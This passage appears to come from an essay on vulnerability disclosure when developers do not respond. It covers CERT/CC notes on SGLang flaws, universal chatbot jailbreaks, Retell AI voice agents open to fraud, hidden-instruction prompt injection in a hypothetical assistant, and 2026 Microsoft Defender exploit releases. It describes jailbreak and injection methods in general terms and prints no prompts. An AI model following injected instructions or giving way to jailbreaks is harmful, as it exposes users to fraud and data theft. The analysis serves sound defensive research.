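| 20 April | 1 | Run code on the server through a malicious model file | Version 0.5.11, by 26 May |
| 18 May | 3 | Run code on the server, or write files to it | None when 0.5.17 was the newest version |
| 16 July | 1 | Run code on the server | None at publication |
| 30 July | 6 | Run code, read internal files, steal passwords or copy the model's weights | None at publication |

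Running code on the server is the worst of these outcomes, because the attacker can then read whatever is stored there and use the server to reach other machines on the network. Organisations that run their own models often do so to keep sensitive data away from outside companies, so such a break-in is especially unwelcome.

The March case went fairly well. Orca Security found the flaws and reported them through CERT/CC, where vulnerability researcher Christopher Cullen contributed further analysis. By 7 April, CERT/CC had revised its note to tell users that version 0.5.10 fixed the problems.

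Stuart Beck found that a malicious model file could take over an SGLang server that loaded it and used one particular feature, a flaw rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity. SGLang's maintainers did not respond in April. CERT/CC published its note with no patch available and recommended replacing one component in SGLang's code with a more restricted version. That was sound advice for a deployer with a programmer to spare, but a small organisation that had only installed the software could do little except avoid model files from strangers.

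Beck also put an exploit in a public code repository, and CERT/CC linked to it. The official catalogue entry, the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-5760* (2026), includes an assessment by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency and CERT/CC's sponsor. On the day the note came out, CISA recorded that a proof of concept existed, that attackers could automate the attack, and that a successful attack would give them total control. SGLang users had no official fix that day, although the exploit was already public.

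After failing to get a reply, CERT/CC seems to have written the fix itself. By 29 April the catalogue entry linked to a proposed change to SGLang's code, which the maintainers included in version 0.5.11. In its release notes, SGLang credits the change to a first-time contributor with the account name "ccullen-cert", which appears to match Christopher Cullen, who wrote CERT/CC's note.

The maintainers had ignored or missed the coordinator's messages, but they accepted a finished fix when it arrived through their everyday work channel, which suggests that they were not refusing to deal with the flaw. It is hard to say how much the publicity helped, because the note, the exploit and the fix all arrived within about nine days of each other.

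Antiproof reported the flaws in the May note to the maintainers on 10 March and heard nothing. The note credits Antiproof's researcher Alon Shakevsky. CERT/CC notified the maintainers on 2 April and published the note, *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026), 46 days later, almost ten weeks after Antiproof's first message. CERT/CC had no patch to offer, so it told users to keep the service away from untrusted networks and control which other machines could reach it.

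That advice blocks attackers on the internet but doesn't fix the flaws. It is unclear how many deployments needed it, because CERT/CC and Antiproof disagreed about one of the flaws. CERT/CC wrote that SGLang exposes the weak point to the internet by default. Antiproof wrote that the code keeps it private by default, but that every example in the official installation guide uses an exposed setup. A maintainer could easily have settled this. When a developer doesn't respond, the coordinator loses the person best placed to correct its warning, as well as the person who could fix the flaw.

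Antiproof published its own technical account of the May flaws, including code, but repairs did not follow as they had in April. According to Secualive's *SGLangにおける複数の脆弱性* (2026), a copy of an entry in Japan's public vulnerability database, version 0.5.11 fixed the April flaw, but users had only workarounds for the three from May. *sglang@0.5.15*, a listing of known flaws by the security company Snyk, still showed no fixed version for any of the three when 0.5.17 was the latest release. Such listings can miss a partial repair, but six version numbers after 0.5.11 is a long wait for fixes to flaws this serious.

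Antiproof's report of 10 March also included a fourth flaw, which Orca Security had found independently and published the next day. Waiting 90 days would therefore not have kept the flaw secret. Anthropic shortened its deadlines because of this kind of rediscovery.

By July the maintainers' behaviour looked less like neglect. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) again reported no patch and no response, but it credited the maintainers with progress on the underlying problem because they had started to move the program to a safer data format. Users could already change a setting to avoid the risky format for some tasks, but SGLang still used it by default.

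Two weeks later, CERT/CC published the largest batch in *SGLang contains six different vulnerabilities including RCE, data exfiltration, and credential disclosure*, after what it described as unsuccessful attempts to reach the maintainers. Attackers could exploit most of the six flaws without logging in. One flaw let them copy a model's weights, which would hurt a company that had trained its own model and never meant to release it, because the company couldn't get the copy back. CERT/CC repeated its advice about networks and the safer setting, and added that users should switch off any features they did not need. Action1, which sells patching software, lists verified public proofs of concept for at least two of the six flaws on its page *CVE-2026-15969*.

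The finders' choices varied less than the repairs. In April, May and July, technical material that could help an attacker was public before or soon after the maintainers had a fix, and CERT/CC didn't have to publish any of it. A coordinator that publishes only a cautious summary doesn't control how much an attacker can learn elsewhere.

### Two jailbreaks that worked on most of the big chatbots

In April 2025 CERT/CC published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, a note on one jailbreak reported by David Kuzsmar and another reported by Jacob Liddle. Each worked on several chatbots with almost identical wording. According to the note, an attacker could use them to get instructions on topics such as drugs, weapons, phishing emails and malicious software.

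CERT/CC can decline a case for low severity, and it judged these jailbreaks to be of low severity on their own. It took the case anyway because it was worried that a single technique could defeat so many companies' safeguards, which suggested that the models shared a weakness.

It contacted seven developers, five of them on 6 March, and published on 25 April.

| Developer | Country | Notified (2025) | Status, Kuzsmar's jailbreak | Status, Liddle's jailbreak | Statement |
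|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | China | 6 March | Not affected | Unknown | Yes, dated 27 March |
| Anthropic | United States | 6 March | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| Google | United States | 6 March | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| Mistral AI | France | 6 March | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| OpenAI | United States | 6 March | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| Meta | United States | 18 March | Unknown | Unknown | None |
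| X | United States | 8 April | Unknown | Unknown | None |

Microsoft's Copilot is on CERT/CC's list of affected products for both jailbreaks, but Microsoft has no entry of its own.

DeepSeek, the only company with a statement in the note, took three weeks to reply. The report had apparently included what looked like the model's internal settings and its system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives a model. DeepSeek said that the model had made these up and that nothing had leaked. It considered the case "a traditional jailbreak attack", not an architectural vulnerability, and promised to keep improving the model's protections.

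DeepSeek's status, "Not affected", is misleading on its own. The company conceded that the jailbreak worked on its model but disputed whether that counted as a vulnerability, much as Google keeps jailbreaks out of its vulnerability programme. CERT/CC kept DeepSeek on its own list of affected services for both jailbreaks. DeepSeek was also affected under the wider definition of a flaw that Longpre and colleagues use.

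The other six entries are harder to interpret. CERT/CC wrote in the same note that various affected developers had provided statements and changed their services to block the jailbreak, but it printed only DeepSeek's statement. Perhaps some companies replied privately and did not want their statements published. The missing statements suggest that these companies did not answer publicly, but are poor evidence that they did nothing. The companies run their chatbots on their own servers, so they could have changed them without telling anyone.

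The companies notified on 6 March also had more time to respond before publication (50 days) than Meta (38) or X (17). Seventeen days of silence would barely satisfy the two-week condition in CERT/CC's test of non-response, so X's blank entry should count for less than OpenAI's.

The only published reply to the American coordinator came from a Chinese company, while five American companies and a French one left their entries blank. One reply out of seven can't show that Chinese developers answer more often, but it does show that a finder has no good reason to skip the private report just because the developer is in another country.

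The note lists no protective steps for users, and it is hard to think of any that would have helped. The public can't stop a stranger from asking a chatbot for a phishing email, whereas a company running SGLang can take its server off the public internet. The note also has no CVE numbers, which is consistent with the CVE Program's reluctance to count this kind of bypass as a vulnerability.

### Retell AI: when the fault is a lack of guardrails

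Retell AI sells a service for building voice agents, AI systems that talk on the phone in a human-sounding voice. Businesses use them to answer questions and do routine tasks. Keegan Parr reported that the service had too few guardrails (filters and limits that stop a model from doing harmful things) and that criminals could use it to make convincing fake calls in large numbers.

CERT/CC contacted Retell AI on 29 August 2025 and notified Bland AI, Lindy, Synthflow AI and Vapi AI in late September. None of the five had given a statement by 24 November, when CERT/CC published its note. Retell AI had had 87 days to respond by then, nearly twice the usual period before publication, and the others had had about two months.

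*Lack of Sufficient Guardrails Lead to Excessive Agency* (Kriplani, 2025), a note for CERT/CC, describes the fault as "excessive agency", meaning that the voice agents had more freedom and more functions than they should. It is debatable whether this is a vulnerability, because the attacker uses the product much as an honest customer would, without breaking into anything. They sign up and write some instructions, and the people in danger are those who answer the agents' calls.

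Under Cattell and colleagues' definition, the answer depends on what Retell AI says its product is for. If the company rules out fraud, an agent that readily commits fraud is acting outside its intended scope. Retell AI might reply that any telephone service can carry a fraudulent call and that policing customers is a job for its abuse team. It did not make that argument to CERT/CC, so the note contains only the finder's side.

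It is also hard to tell when a flaw like this has been fixed. A deployer of SGLang can check whether its version contains a fix, but no version number shows that a voice agent has enough guardrails. A company could add some filters, announce that it had dealt with the problem and still have a product that scammers find useful. Kriplani recommended limiting what the agents can do and having a person approve tasks that are risky or involve many calls. These measures are sensible, but they don't give either side a test for deciding that the problem is resolved.

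She advised the public not to give sensitive information to an AI voice agent. That is reasonable, but it assumes people can tell when they are talking to one, and the danger in the report was that the calls sound human.

The note contains even less about the other four companies. It lists them and the dates CERT/CC wrote to them, but its description of the fault covers only Retell AI. A business using Vapi AI can't learn from the entry whether Vapi's guardrails are any better. "Unknown" is a fair label, but a customer may read it as an accusation. A company can still correct that impression by sending CERT/CC a statement.

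### Publishing without the power to compel

CERT/CC can't order anyone to repair a product because its agreement with a developer is voluntary. A developer who ignores the emails, the draft and the reminder faces no penalty from CERT/CC beyond the published note. That may be enough for a company with customers to reassure, but it had much less effect on SGLang's maintainers, who stayed silent through four notes in a row.

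A coordinator has more influence over the people who use the product. Before publication, CERT/CC may share a report with anyone it trusts who can help with a solution, including outside experts, companies whose own products are not vulnerable, and operators of critical infrastructure if it thinks they are at risk. When the developer is silent, a private warning to a large deployer may protect more people than another message to the developer. The finder usually can't send such a warning, because a stranger seldom knows who runs the software and is unlikely to be believed.

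How much a coordinator can do depends on the kind of product. Deployers of SGLang could act on a warning because they controlled their own servers, and an outsider could write the April repair because the code was public. Neither is possible with a hosted chatbot, where only the developer can change the model or its filters. If Anthropic or OpenAI doesn't answer a jailbreak report, CERT/CC can do little more than publish the date it emailed the company and wait for a reply.

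## How much detail to publish when there is no fix

A finder who has decided to go public still has to choose how much to publish. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* distinguishes between limited and full disclosure. Limited disclosure gives users enough information to protect themselves but withholds the proof of concept or other technical details. Full disclosure typically includes exploit code. CERT/CC's *Why Coordinate* also raises the possibility of acknowledging a vulnerability without giving any details.

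### From a bare notice to a ready-made tool

Suppose a desktop AI assistant can run commands on its user's computer, and a finder discovers that it follows instructions hidden in documents. The developer has not replied. The finder could publish any of the following, from least to most detailed.

| What the finder publishes | What users and deployers gain | What other defenders gain | What attackers gain | What the finder still holds back |
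|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Notice:** the assistant has a serious flaw, reported on 1 September | A reason to question the developer | The name of a product to examine | The same | Everything about the flaw |
| **Warning:** don't let the assistant open strangers' documents | A way to reduce the danger today | Advice they can pass on | The general kind of attack | The cause and the method |
| **Technical explanation:** how the assistant mistakes text for a command | A way to judge whether their own set-up is exposed | Enough to write a repair or check similar products | The idea, but not a finished attack | The document that triggers the flaw |
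| **Harmless demonstration:** a document that makes the assistant open the calculator | A test for their own machines | Confirmation of the flaw and a way to test repairs | A method they may be able to adapt | Any harmful command |
| **Working exploit:** a document that steals files | Proof of how bad the damage can be | A realistic sample for testing their detection systems | An attack they can use as it stands | Automation |
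| **Ready-made tool:** a program that produces such documents on request | Very little, unless they employ security testers | Faster testing of many machines | An attack that requires no skill | Nothing |

Google Project Zero's early notices give about as little detail as the one in the table. One lists Apple as the developer and macOS Frameworks as the product, with a report date of 30 October 2026 and a deadline of 28 January 2027. The team reasons that all complex software has vulnerabilities, so an attacker learns very little from hearing that someone has found one in a large product. That reasoning is less reassuring for a small AI tool, because an attacker who knows its name may not have much code to search.

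A warning needs more detail than a notice because its purpose is to make people act. In *Public Awareness*, CERT/CC says disclosure fails if recipients don't learn enough to act. If there is no fix, the most useful advice may be to stop using the product. Householder and colleagues recall that CERT/CC caused controversy in 2004 by advising people to use a different browser. Someone who uses a chatbot at home can follow similar advice in minutes, but a company that has built its customer service on one model can't.

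Once a technical explanation is public, the finder can't control who turns it into an exploit. Publishing only a repair can also lead to an exploit. Google Project Zero considers a public change to source code usually equivalent to disclosure, because attackers study such changes to work out what was wrong. So an outsider who writes a repair for an open-source project whose developers don't respond, as CERT/CC seems to have done for SGLang, also gives attackers a clue to the flaw.

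Calling a demonstration "harmless" can also be misleading, because an attacker may be able to keep the method and replace the calculator it opens with something worse. A finder who wants to let deployers test their systems should therefore ask how much work that replacement would take. If it would take a few minutes, the demonstration is close to a working exploit.

The finder could release information in stages, with a notice in the first week, a warning when the deadline passes and a technical explanation a month later, and never release the exploit. If the developer is unresponsive, the finder needs to choose dates or conditions for these steps in advance, because a fix may never come. CERT/CC accepts that finders may hold back vulnerabilities that endanger lives until few vulnerable systems remain in use, but wants them to reconsider if attackers exploit the vulnerability or learn of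 it.

Sometimes nobody can provide a fix. CERT/CC once published a note about a weakness in all classifiers trained by gradient descent, a standard method that adjusts a model step by step to reduce its errors. Attackers can alter an input so that such a classifier mislabels it. Householder and colleagues note that the inventors of the method could not repair other people's products, and that it was hard even to find out which products used it. Anyone who waited for a fix before explaining such a weakness would never explain it.

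### The case for releasing a working exploit

The classic exchange on this question was in late 2001, after several computer worms had caused heavy damage. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001), Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's Security Response Center, argued against publishing exploits. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer who ran a security company, replied the next month in his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram* (2001).

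Schneier argued that developers would deny anything less than a demonstration. They could say a flaw wasn't real if a researcher published only a vague statement, or call it theoretical if the researcher published the science without code. His example was Niels Ferguson, who found a flaw in Intel's system for encrypting digital video but withheld the details because he feared prosecution under US copyright law. Intel dismissed the break as theoretical and maintained that the system was secure, and customers had no way to check who was right. Elias Levy of the security website SecurityFocus likewise told Government Technology that many developers call a problem theoretical until someone writes an exploit.

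This is a good argument for writing an exploit but a weaker one for publishing it, because the finder can send it privately to the developer, and to a coordinator if the developer doesn't reply. A developer who has said nothing hasn't made a claim that needs refuting. But if the developer publicly denies the flaw, publishing the exploit helps, because customers then need evidence that doesn't come from either side.

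Exploits are also useful for testing. Schneier even said that demonstration code was the only way to verify that a patch worked. Mojang's untested Minecraft fix shows why testing matters, although Mojang already had the proof of concept and didn't use it. Google Project Zero says that concrete examples also help network administrators decide which patches to install first and security experts detect some attacks.

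Shawn Hernan of CERT/CC disagreed. He told NewsFactor, in *Full Disclosure*, that an exploit goes beyond what people need to secure a system. He thought there were many better ways to check whether a system was vulnerable, and that nobody should have to destroy their own system to find out. He had a point for ordinary software, since the version number often shows whether a system is vulnerable. The version number is less helpful for AI products, because two companies may use the same model with different instructions, filters and tools, so a prompt injection that succeeds at one may fail at the other. Each company would have to try the attack, or something like it, to know whether it works on their product.

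The last argument for publishing an exploit is that it pressures developers to respond. Schneier recalled that when CERT published nothing until a fix was ready, developers had no reason to hurry, and many vulnerabilities stayed unfixed for years. After researchers began to publish, he wrote, companies rushed to repair flaws and announce how quickly they had done it. But researchers published descriptions, deadlines and exploits over the same period, so it's unclear how much the exploits contributed. A frightening description in the press might have been enough to embarrass a company.

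### The case against

Culp's main evidence was five worms: Code Red, Lion, Sadmind, Ramen and Nimda. All of them exploited vulnerabilities for which someone had published step-by-step instructions. The worms used the same techniques as the instructions, and in some cases the same file names and exploit code, so it is hard to argue that the worms' writers had worked everything out independently.

Schneier accepted much of this. He wrote that software separates skill from ability, because once somebody has written a tool, people who could never have discovered the flaw can exploit it, and the tool can be copied for free. He thought the danger rose by orders of magnitude at that point. He pictured danger as a graph over time and called the area under the curve the "window of exposure". Publication raises the curve but can also shorten it by hurrying the repair. If the developer never responds,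 publication increases the danger without ending it sooner.

Culp also argued that administrators don't need to know how a vulnerability works to protect against it, just as people don't need to know how to cause a headache to take an aspirin. They need to know which products are affected, what an attacker could do and what to do about it. This argument depends on a remedy being available. Culp assumed that the developer would work on a patch and that the finder would publish afterwards. He didn't discuss what happens when a developer ignores the report, and under his rule, the finder would wait indefinitely.

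Culp's evidence about worms is also relevant when there is no fix. Developers had released patches long before the worms spread, in some cases up to a year before, but few people had installed them. If a published exploit could do so much damage when a patch was available, it could presumably do more when there was none. But Culp conceded that some worm authors were quite smart and would manage without help. The five worms show that criminals copy published exploits, but not how many attacks would have happened anyway.

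Publishing can also be unfair to users. The finder gets the credit and the developer might suffer some bad publicity, but the users are the ones who get attacked, though they did not ignore the report and may not be able to stop using the product. Schneier, who sold security services himself, warned that people often publish to promote something they sell, but added that a selfish motive doesn't make the information bad.

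The two men were closer than the tone of their essays suggests. Schneier called it irresponsible, and possibly criminal, to distribute easy-to-use exploits. He also opposed publishing vulnerabilities in critical systems that nobody can easily fix, such as air traffic control, if an attack would cause serious harm. Culp approved of diagnostic tools if they did no damage and only a legitimate administrator could use them. They disagreed mainly about detailed explanations and demonstration code, and that disagreement depended largely on whether attackers already knew about the flaw. Schneier pointed out that attackers sometimes know of a flaw before the developer does. When they do, secrecy mostly stops users from learning about it, but if nobody else has found the flaw, publication may lead to attacks that would not otherwise have happened.

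### What CERT/CC and Project Zero do with exploit code

When CERT/CC adopted its 45-day deadline in October 2000, it promised: "We will not distribute exploits." In its experience, attackers would use an exploit to harm far more people than it could help. CERT/CC's current policy keeps the deadline but drops the promise. Its practice has always been less strict than the promise sounds, because its advisories can lead readers to exploits it wouldn't host. Levy observed in 2000 that three of CERT's last four advisories linked to SecurityFocus, which did publish exploits. In 2026, CERT/CC linked to Stuart Beck's public exploit for SGLang.

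When Google Project Zero publishes an unpatched vulnerability at its deadline, the report often includes proof-of-concept code. The team argues that this does little to help attackers. A report typically reveals only one of the several flaws that an attacker would have to combine, and anyone able to do the remaining work could probably find another way in. A patch also tends to arrive soon after a missed deadline. The team excludes "full chain" exploits from this argument, which carry out the whole attack and which criminals may quickly reuse.

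These reasons make sense for the bugs Project Zero usually finds, but they apply poorly to an AI product whose developer doesn't respond. A patch may not arrive soon, or ever, and a single flaw can be enough for an attack if the AI agent already has permission to read files and run programs. Project Zero itself says that attackers who use public bugs prefer those that need little further development, such as design flaws and logic errors. Many prompt injections seem to belong in that group.

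The team is also reluctant to share reports privately with affected organisations, because it has seen such arrangements increase the risk of leaks and delay patches. If the developer is unresponsive, there is no patch to delay, so this objection is weaker against the private warnings that CERT/CC may give trusted operators.

### Why safeguard bypasses are different

With a jailbreak, the prompt is the exploit. An attacker only has to paste it into a chatbot, which takes no programming skill, so the exploit is hardly different from a ready-made tool.

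A technical explanation is also risky. An attacker might need weeks to turn a description of a browser memory error into a working attack, but may be able to write their own version of a jailbreak in an afternoon after reading one sentence about the trick behind it, or ask another AI model to write it. The finder may therefore have to publish only a warning, or describe only the broad family the jailbreak belongs to.

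It is just as hard to make a harmless demonstration. A finder might publish a prompt that gets a chatbot to swear, reasoning that swearing hurts nobody. But if the jailbreak is universal, a reader can use the same method to get instructions for making a weapon.

The finder should treat the prompt and the chatbot's answer separately. It may become reasonable to publish the prompt once it has stopped working, but there is never a good reason to publish accurate instructions for making a nerve agent. A repair stops a software exploit from stealing more files, but these instructions would stay dangerous after the developer had blocked the prompt, because people could copy them and use them without the chatbot.

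The benefits of publication are smaller too. CERT/CC could not give the public any protective steps for the two jailbreaks it described in 2025, and publishing a full prompt would not have changed that. Deployers who build on the model might want the prompt to test their own filters, but the finder or a coordinator could give it to them privately. Publication still puts pressure on the developer and helps researchers who study defences.

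A jailbreak is fairly safe to publish if it only makes a model rude or only produces information that anyone can find in a library. But the finder should have good evidence that it doesn't work on more dangerous requests, and a model's refusal of one such request is weak evidence.

Prompt injection is more like an ordinary software flaw, because the product's users can often protect themselves by revoking a permission or keeping untrusted documents away from the system. A warning is therefore useful even when there is no fix. But the hidden instructions are text, so an attacker can copy them as easily as a jailbreak.

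### When a success rate and a redacted answer are enough

A finder can often support a claim about a jailbreak without publishing the jailbreak itself, by reporting how often it worked and showing answers with the dangerous parts removed. To interpret the success rate, readers need to know which model the finder tested and when, what kinds of request they used, how many times they tried and who judged the answers. They also need to know how the model responded to the same requests without the jailbreak, because it may have answered them anyway.

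The number of attempts matters more than people might expect. If a jailbreak works in all *n* independent attempts, the lowest true success rate consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is 0.05^(1/*n*). This is about 55% for five attempts, 86% for 20 and 94% for 50, so a method shown working in five out of five screenshots could still fail almost half the time.

A low success rate doesn't make a jailbreak safe, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 10% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. This assumes the attempts are independent and the developer doesn't notice and block the account. A developer who dismisses a report because the jailbreak "usually fails" would need to show that they can catch people who keep trying.

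A redacted answer can show that the model stopped refusing, but readers can't tell whether the hidden text was correct. A model could make up a weapon recipe that wouldn't work, just as DeepSeek said its model had made up the settings in CERT/CC's report. An expert in the subject has to read the full answer confidentially to check whether it is correct.

Publishing a success rate and a redacted answer is enough if the developer, or an independent party readers trust, can run the full prompt and confirm the result. Otherwise, readers have to rely on the finder's claim that the attack works.

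### What security conferences require of authors

Many finders are academics, who need to publish enough detail for reviewers to believe them. The large security conferences have rules on disclosure and on sharing "artifacts", meaning the code, data and other material behind a paper.

USENIX expected researchers submitting to its 2026 security symposium to disclose vulnerabilities to the responsible parties as soon as they discovered them, unless they had convincing reasons to wait (*Announcement and Call for Papers*, 2026). Authors had to state whom they had told and the outcome. USENIX did not require a reply or a repair, so authors whose emails went unanswered could still submit. It suggested considering a coordinator for widespread flaws. It also listed jailbreaks and prompt injection among suitable topics, but reminded authors that sometimes the most ethical choice is not to publish.

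USENIX required authors to share their artifacts or explain why they couldn't. One acceptable reason was to prevent attackers from using a method before defences were in place. In its separate call for artifacts, USENIX said authors might have ethical grounds to withhold some material, such as zero-day exploits, which attack flaws that have no fix. It still expected them to share the rest.

USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) strongly encourages an ethics appendix for the 2027 symposium, whose first submissions were due in August 2026, but no longer requires one as it did in 2026. USENIX also asks authors, where possible, to give reviewers even the artifacts that are too risky to release, which the reviewers must keep confidential. This suits jailbreak research well, since a few experts can test the prompt while the public sees only the results.

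The *Call for Papers* for ACM CCS 2026, another large security conference, encourages authors who can't share everything to provide partial, synthetic or redacted artifacts. These must still let reviewers assess the method, and reviewers may mark a paper down if a central claim depends on material the authors withheld without a convincing reason. ACM CCS also rejects machine-learning papers that merely present collections of examples or trial-and-error probes, so a researcher with a set of successful jailbreaks would have to test them systematically before submitting.

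The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy required authors submitting to its 2026 conference to disclose vulnerabilities by the deadline for replying to reviewers, which fell 81 days after submission in the first round and 96 days in the second. A research ethics committee could recommend rejecting a paper that reviewers had flagged. The symposium keeps the same disclosure rule for 2027 and requires authors who develop new attacks to discuss in detail how people could use them for harm.

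While a paper is under review, USENIX lets its authors disclose vulnerabilities to developers or the public. IEEE lets authors tell developers but asks them not to advertise their results widely. It also asks them to contact the organisers if special circumstances call for an exception. An author submitting to IEEE should therefore ask for an exception before warning users if the developer has not responded.

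## What publication does to attacks and to repairs

Whether publishing an exploit does more good than harm depends on how much it increases attacks, how many users it prompts to protect themselves, and how much it speeds up the repair. A rough calculation shows which of these effects matter most.

### A worked comparison

The figures in this example are invented. The harm is the expected number of users who fall victim to an attack:

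victims = users × share unprotected × monthly attack rate × months exposed

Suppose an AI product has 10,000 users and a serious flaw, and its developer doesn't answer the person who found it. If the finder stays silent, nobody takes precautions, and the few attackers who already know of the flaw hit 0.1% of users a month, or 120 in a year. If the finder publishes a working exploit, the attack rate rises to 1% a month, but 30% of users protect themselves. The number of victims then depends on whether the developer reacts. The table also includes a warning that leaves out the method and so raises the attack rate less.

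| What the finder does | Unprotected users | Monthly attack rate | Months exposed | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | 10,000 | 0.1% | 12 | 120 |
| Publishes an exploit, fix after one month | 7,000 | 1% | 1 | 70 |
| Publishes an exploit, no fix | 7,000 | 1% | 12 | 840 |
| Publishes a warning, fix after three months | 7,000 | 0.2% | 3 | 42 |
| Publishes a warning, no fix | 7,000 | 0.2% | 12 | 168 |

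There are 70 victims a month if the exploit is published, 14 if the warning is published, and 10 if nothing is. Publishing the exploit therefore leads to fewer victims than a year of silence only if the fix arrives within about seven weeks. It leads to fewer victims than the warning only if the fix arrives more than five times as fast as it would after the warning.

If no fix ever comes, any reduction in harm depends on users protecting themselves. When publication multiplies the attack rate by *k*, it reduces harm only if more than 1 − 1/*k* of users take precautions. That threshold is half of users if the attack rate doubles and 90% if it rises tenfold, which is a lot to expect.

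Silence looks worse if criminals are likely to find the flaw themselves. Suppose they find it after some months and quietly reach the same 1% attack rate. Nobody has warned the users, so there are now 100 victims a month. If criminals reach that rate within four months, a year of silence leads to more victims than publishing the exploit at the start, even without a fix.

The formula is crude. It can count the same person twice (counting each person once would reduce the 840 to about 795), and it weights every attack equally, however harmful. It also leaves out the effect on other developers, who may respond faster to reports about their own products after seeing a competitor embarrassed.

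How often attackers exploit unpublished flaws is probably the hardest quantity to know, because victims often can't tell how the attacker got in. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 90 zero-day vulnerabilities that attackers exploited in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. Anthropic alone had reported far more flaws than that to open-source maintainers by November 2026 (5,087), which suggests that attackers never exploit most unpublished flaws. But the zero-day count includes only attacks that somebody noticed.

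The increase in attacks caused by publication is also hard to measure, because nobody can observe the same flaw both kept secret and published. The effect on repairs is hard to measure for the same reason, since a developer who releases a fix after publication may have been about to release it anyway.

### Older studies of disclosure

Economists began estimating these effects in the 2000s, using records of ordinary software. Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and their co-authors did much of the early work. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008), a theoretical paper, Arora, Telang and Hao Xu argued that a developer left to itself will patch later than is best for society, because its customers bear much of the loss. A credible threat of publication can correct this. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Telang and other colleagues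 compared real patch dates and found that developers released patches sooner once a flaw was public.

In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (2006), Arora, Telang and Anand Nandkumar found that public flaws with a patch attracted more attacks on average than secret flaws or public flaws without one. Releasing a patch for a previously secret flaw set off a spike in attacks, probably because attackers learn from the patch and target people who haven't installed it.

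Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham found in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) that attacks came sooner after full disclosure and reached more of the possible targets, but that the total volume of attacks did not rise. Earlier attacks are still harmful if no repair exists yet.

Earlier estimates of how common rediscovery is also differed. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied a private stock of exploits and concluded that outsiders seldom found the same flaws within a year. Also in 2017, Bruce Schneier, Trey Herr and Christopher Morris used bug records from browsers and other software and found rediscovery considerably more common. Perhaps the flaws in the private stock were harder to find. Both studies date from a time when people did most of the searching for flaws.

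### The Microsoft releases of 2026

The best-documented recent case began in April 2026, when a researcher calling himself Nightmare Eclipse, or Chaotic Eclipse, published three working exploits for unpatched flaws in Microsoft Defender, the security program built into Windows. Two of them, BlueHammer and RedSun, let someone with an ordinary account take full control of the computer. The third, UnDefend, interferes with Defender's updates.

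The security company Huntress found all three in use while investigating a break-in. The repair dates in the table come from Help Net Security's *Researcher drops two more Microsoft Defender zero-days* (2026) and Expert Insights' *Six Windows Zero-Days Dropped Without Warning Show the Cracks in Coordinated Disclosure*.

| Exploit | Published (2026) | First use Huntress saw | Repair | Days from publication to use | Days from publication to repair |
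|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueHammer | 2 April | 10 April | 14 April | 8 | 12 |
| RedSun | 16 April | 16 April | 21 May | 0 | 35 |
| UnDefend | 16 April | 16 April | 21 May | 0 | 35 |

(Help Net Security dates the BlueHammer release to 3 April, which would shorten its intervals by a day.)

The attacker almost certainly copied the published work. Huntress confirmed that the BlueHammer file was a build of the code on GitHub. Yet none of the three tools appears to have succeeded in that break-in. Defender blocked BlueHammer four days before the patch came out, and the attacker made several blunders, apparently because they didn't know how to use UnDefend. Schneier's old point that a tool lets unskilled people carry out skilled attacks needs some qualification here. The attacker also used these exploits only after getting in, apparently through a compromised remote-access account.

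One failed break-in does not show that the releases were harmless. Huntress sees only attacks on its own customers. The Record's *Microsoft calls zero-day releases ‘never justifiable’ as researcher threatens to drop more* reported that Microsoft's advisories listed all three flaws as exploited in real attacks. CISA added the flaws to its catalogue of vulnerabilities known to be exploited.

The effect on repairs is harder to judge. Microsoft fixed BlueHammer in its regular April updates and credited Zen Dodd and Yuanpei Xu, rather than Nightmare Eclipse, with reporting it, so it may well have been working on a fix before Nightmare Eclipse published anything. RedSun and UnDefend are better evidence that publication hurries a developer, because Microsoft fixed them outside its monthly schedule. Users still waited five weeks for those fixes, while attackers had needed less than a day to act.

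The researcher published three more exploits in May. When The Record wrote about them late that month, none had a patch and no attacks using them had been confirmed. By early September he had made fourteen releases in five months, according to the security company Cyderes (2026). One of the latest four targeted Kaspersky's security software, and of the companies affected by those four, only Kaspersky reported a repair. The researcher Kevin Beaumont confirmed that three of the four worked and judged that the fourth only caused a crash. As of 4 September, there were no confirmed attacks using any of the four.

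Another release followed in November. Slashdot's *Windows 0-Day Dropped By Disgruntled Researcher Hands Hackers System Rights* (2026) quotes the analyst Will Dormann, who got the exploit to work but found that only one of his many machines met its requirements. Microsoft had no evidence of attacks.

Some working exploits draw attackers within hours, while others draw none that anyone has noticed. The invented example's tenfold increase in the attack rate after publication is plausible for RedSun but may be far too high for the November exploit.

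The researcher and Microsoft disagree about whether the company was unresponsive. The researcher says he tried to report BlueHammer, without success. He also accuses Microsoft of deleting his reporting account, withholding payments and removing his name from an advisory. Microsoft's *A shared responsibility* (2026) says that nobody shared the details with the company before the releases. Nobody has independently verified the researcher's complaints, though The Record lists similar ones from better-known sources. In 2024, for example, Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative criticised Microsoft for failing to acknowledge the initiative when patching a flaw it had reported.

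The researcher was identified in September as Abdelhamid Naceri, a former employee of Microsoft Germany, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Nightmare Eclipse Drops New Microsoft Defender Exploit After Revealing Identity*. His personal feud with Microsoft makes him a poor model for other finders. His public threats to hurt the company suggest that protecting users was not his main concern.

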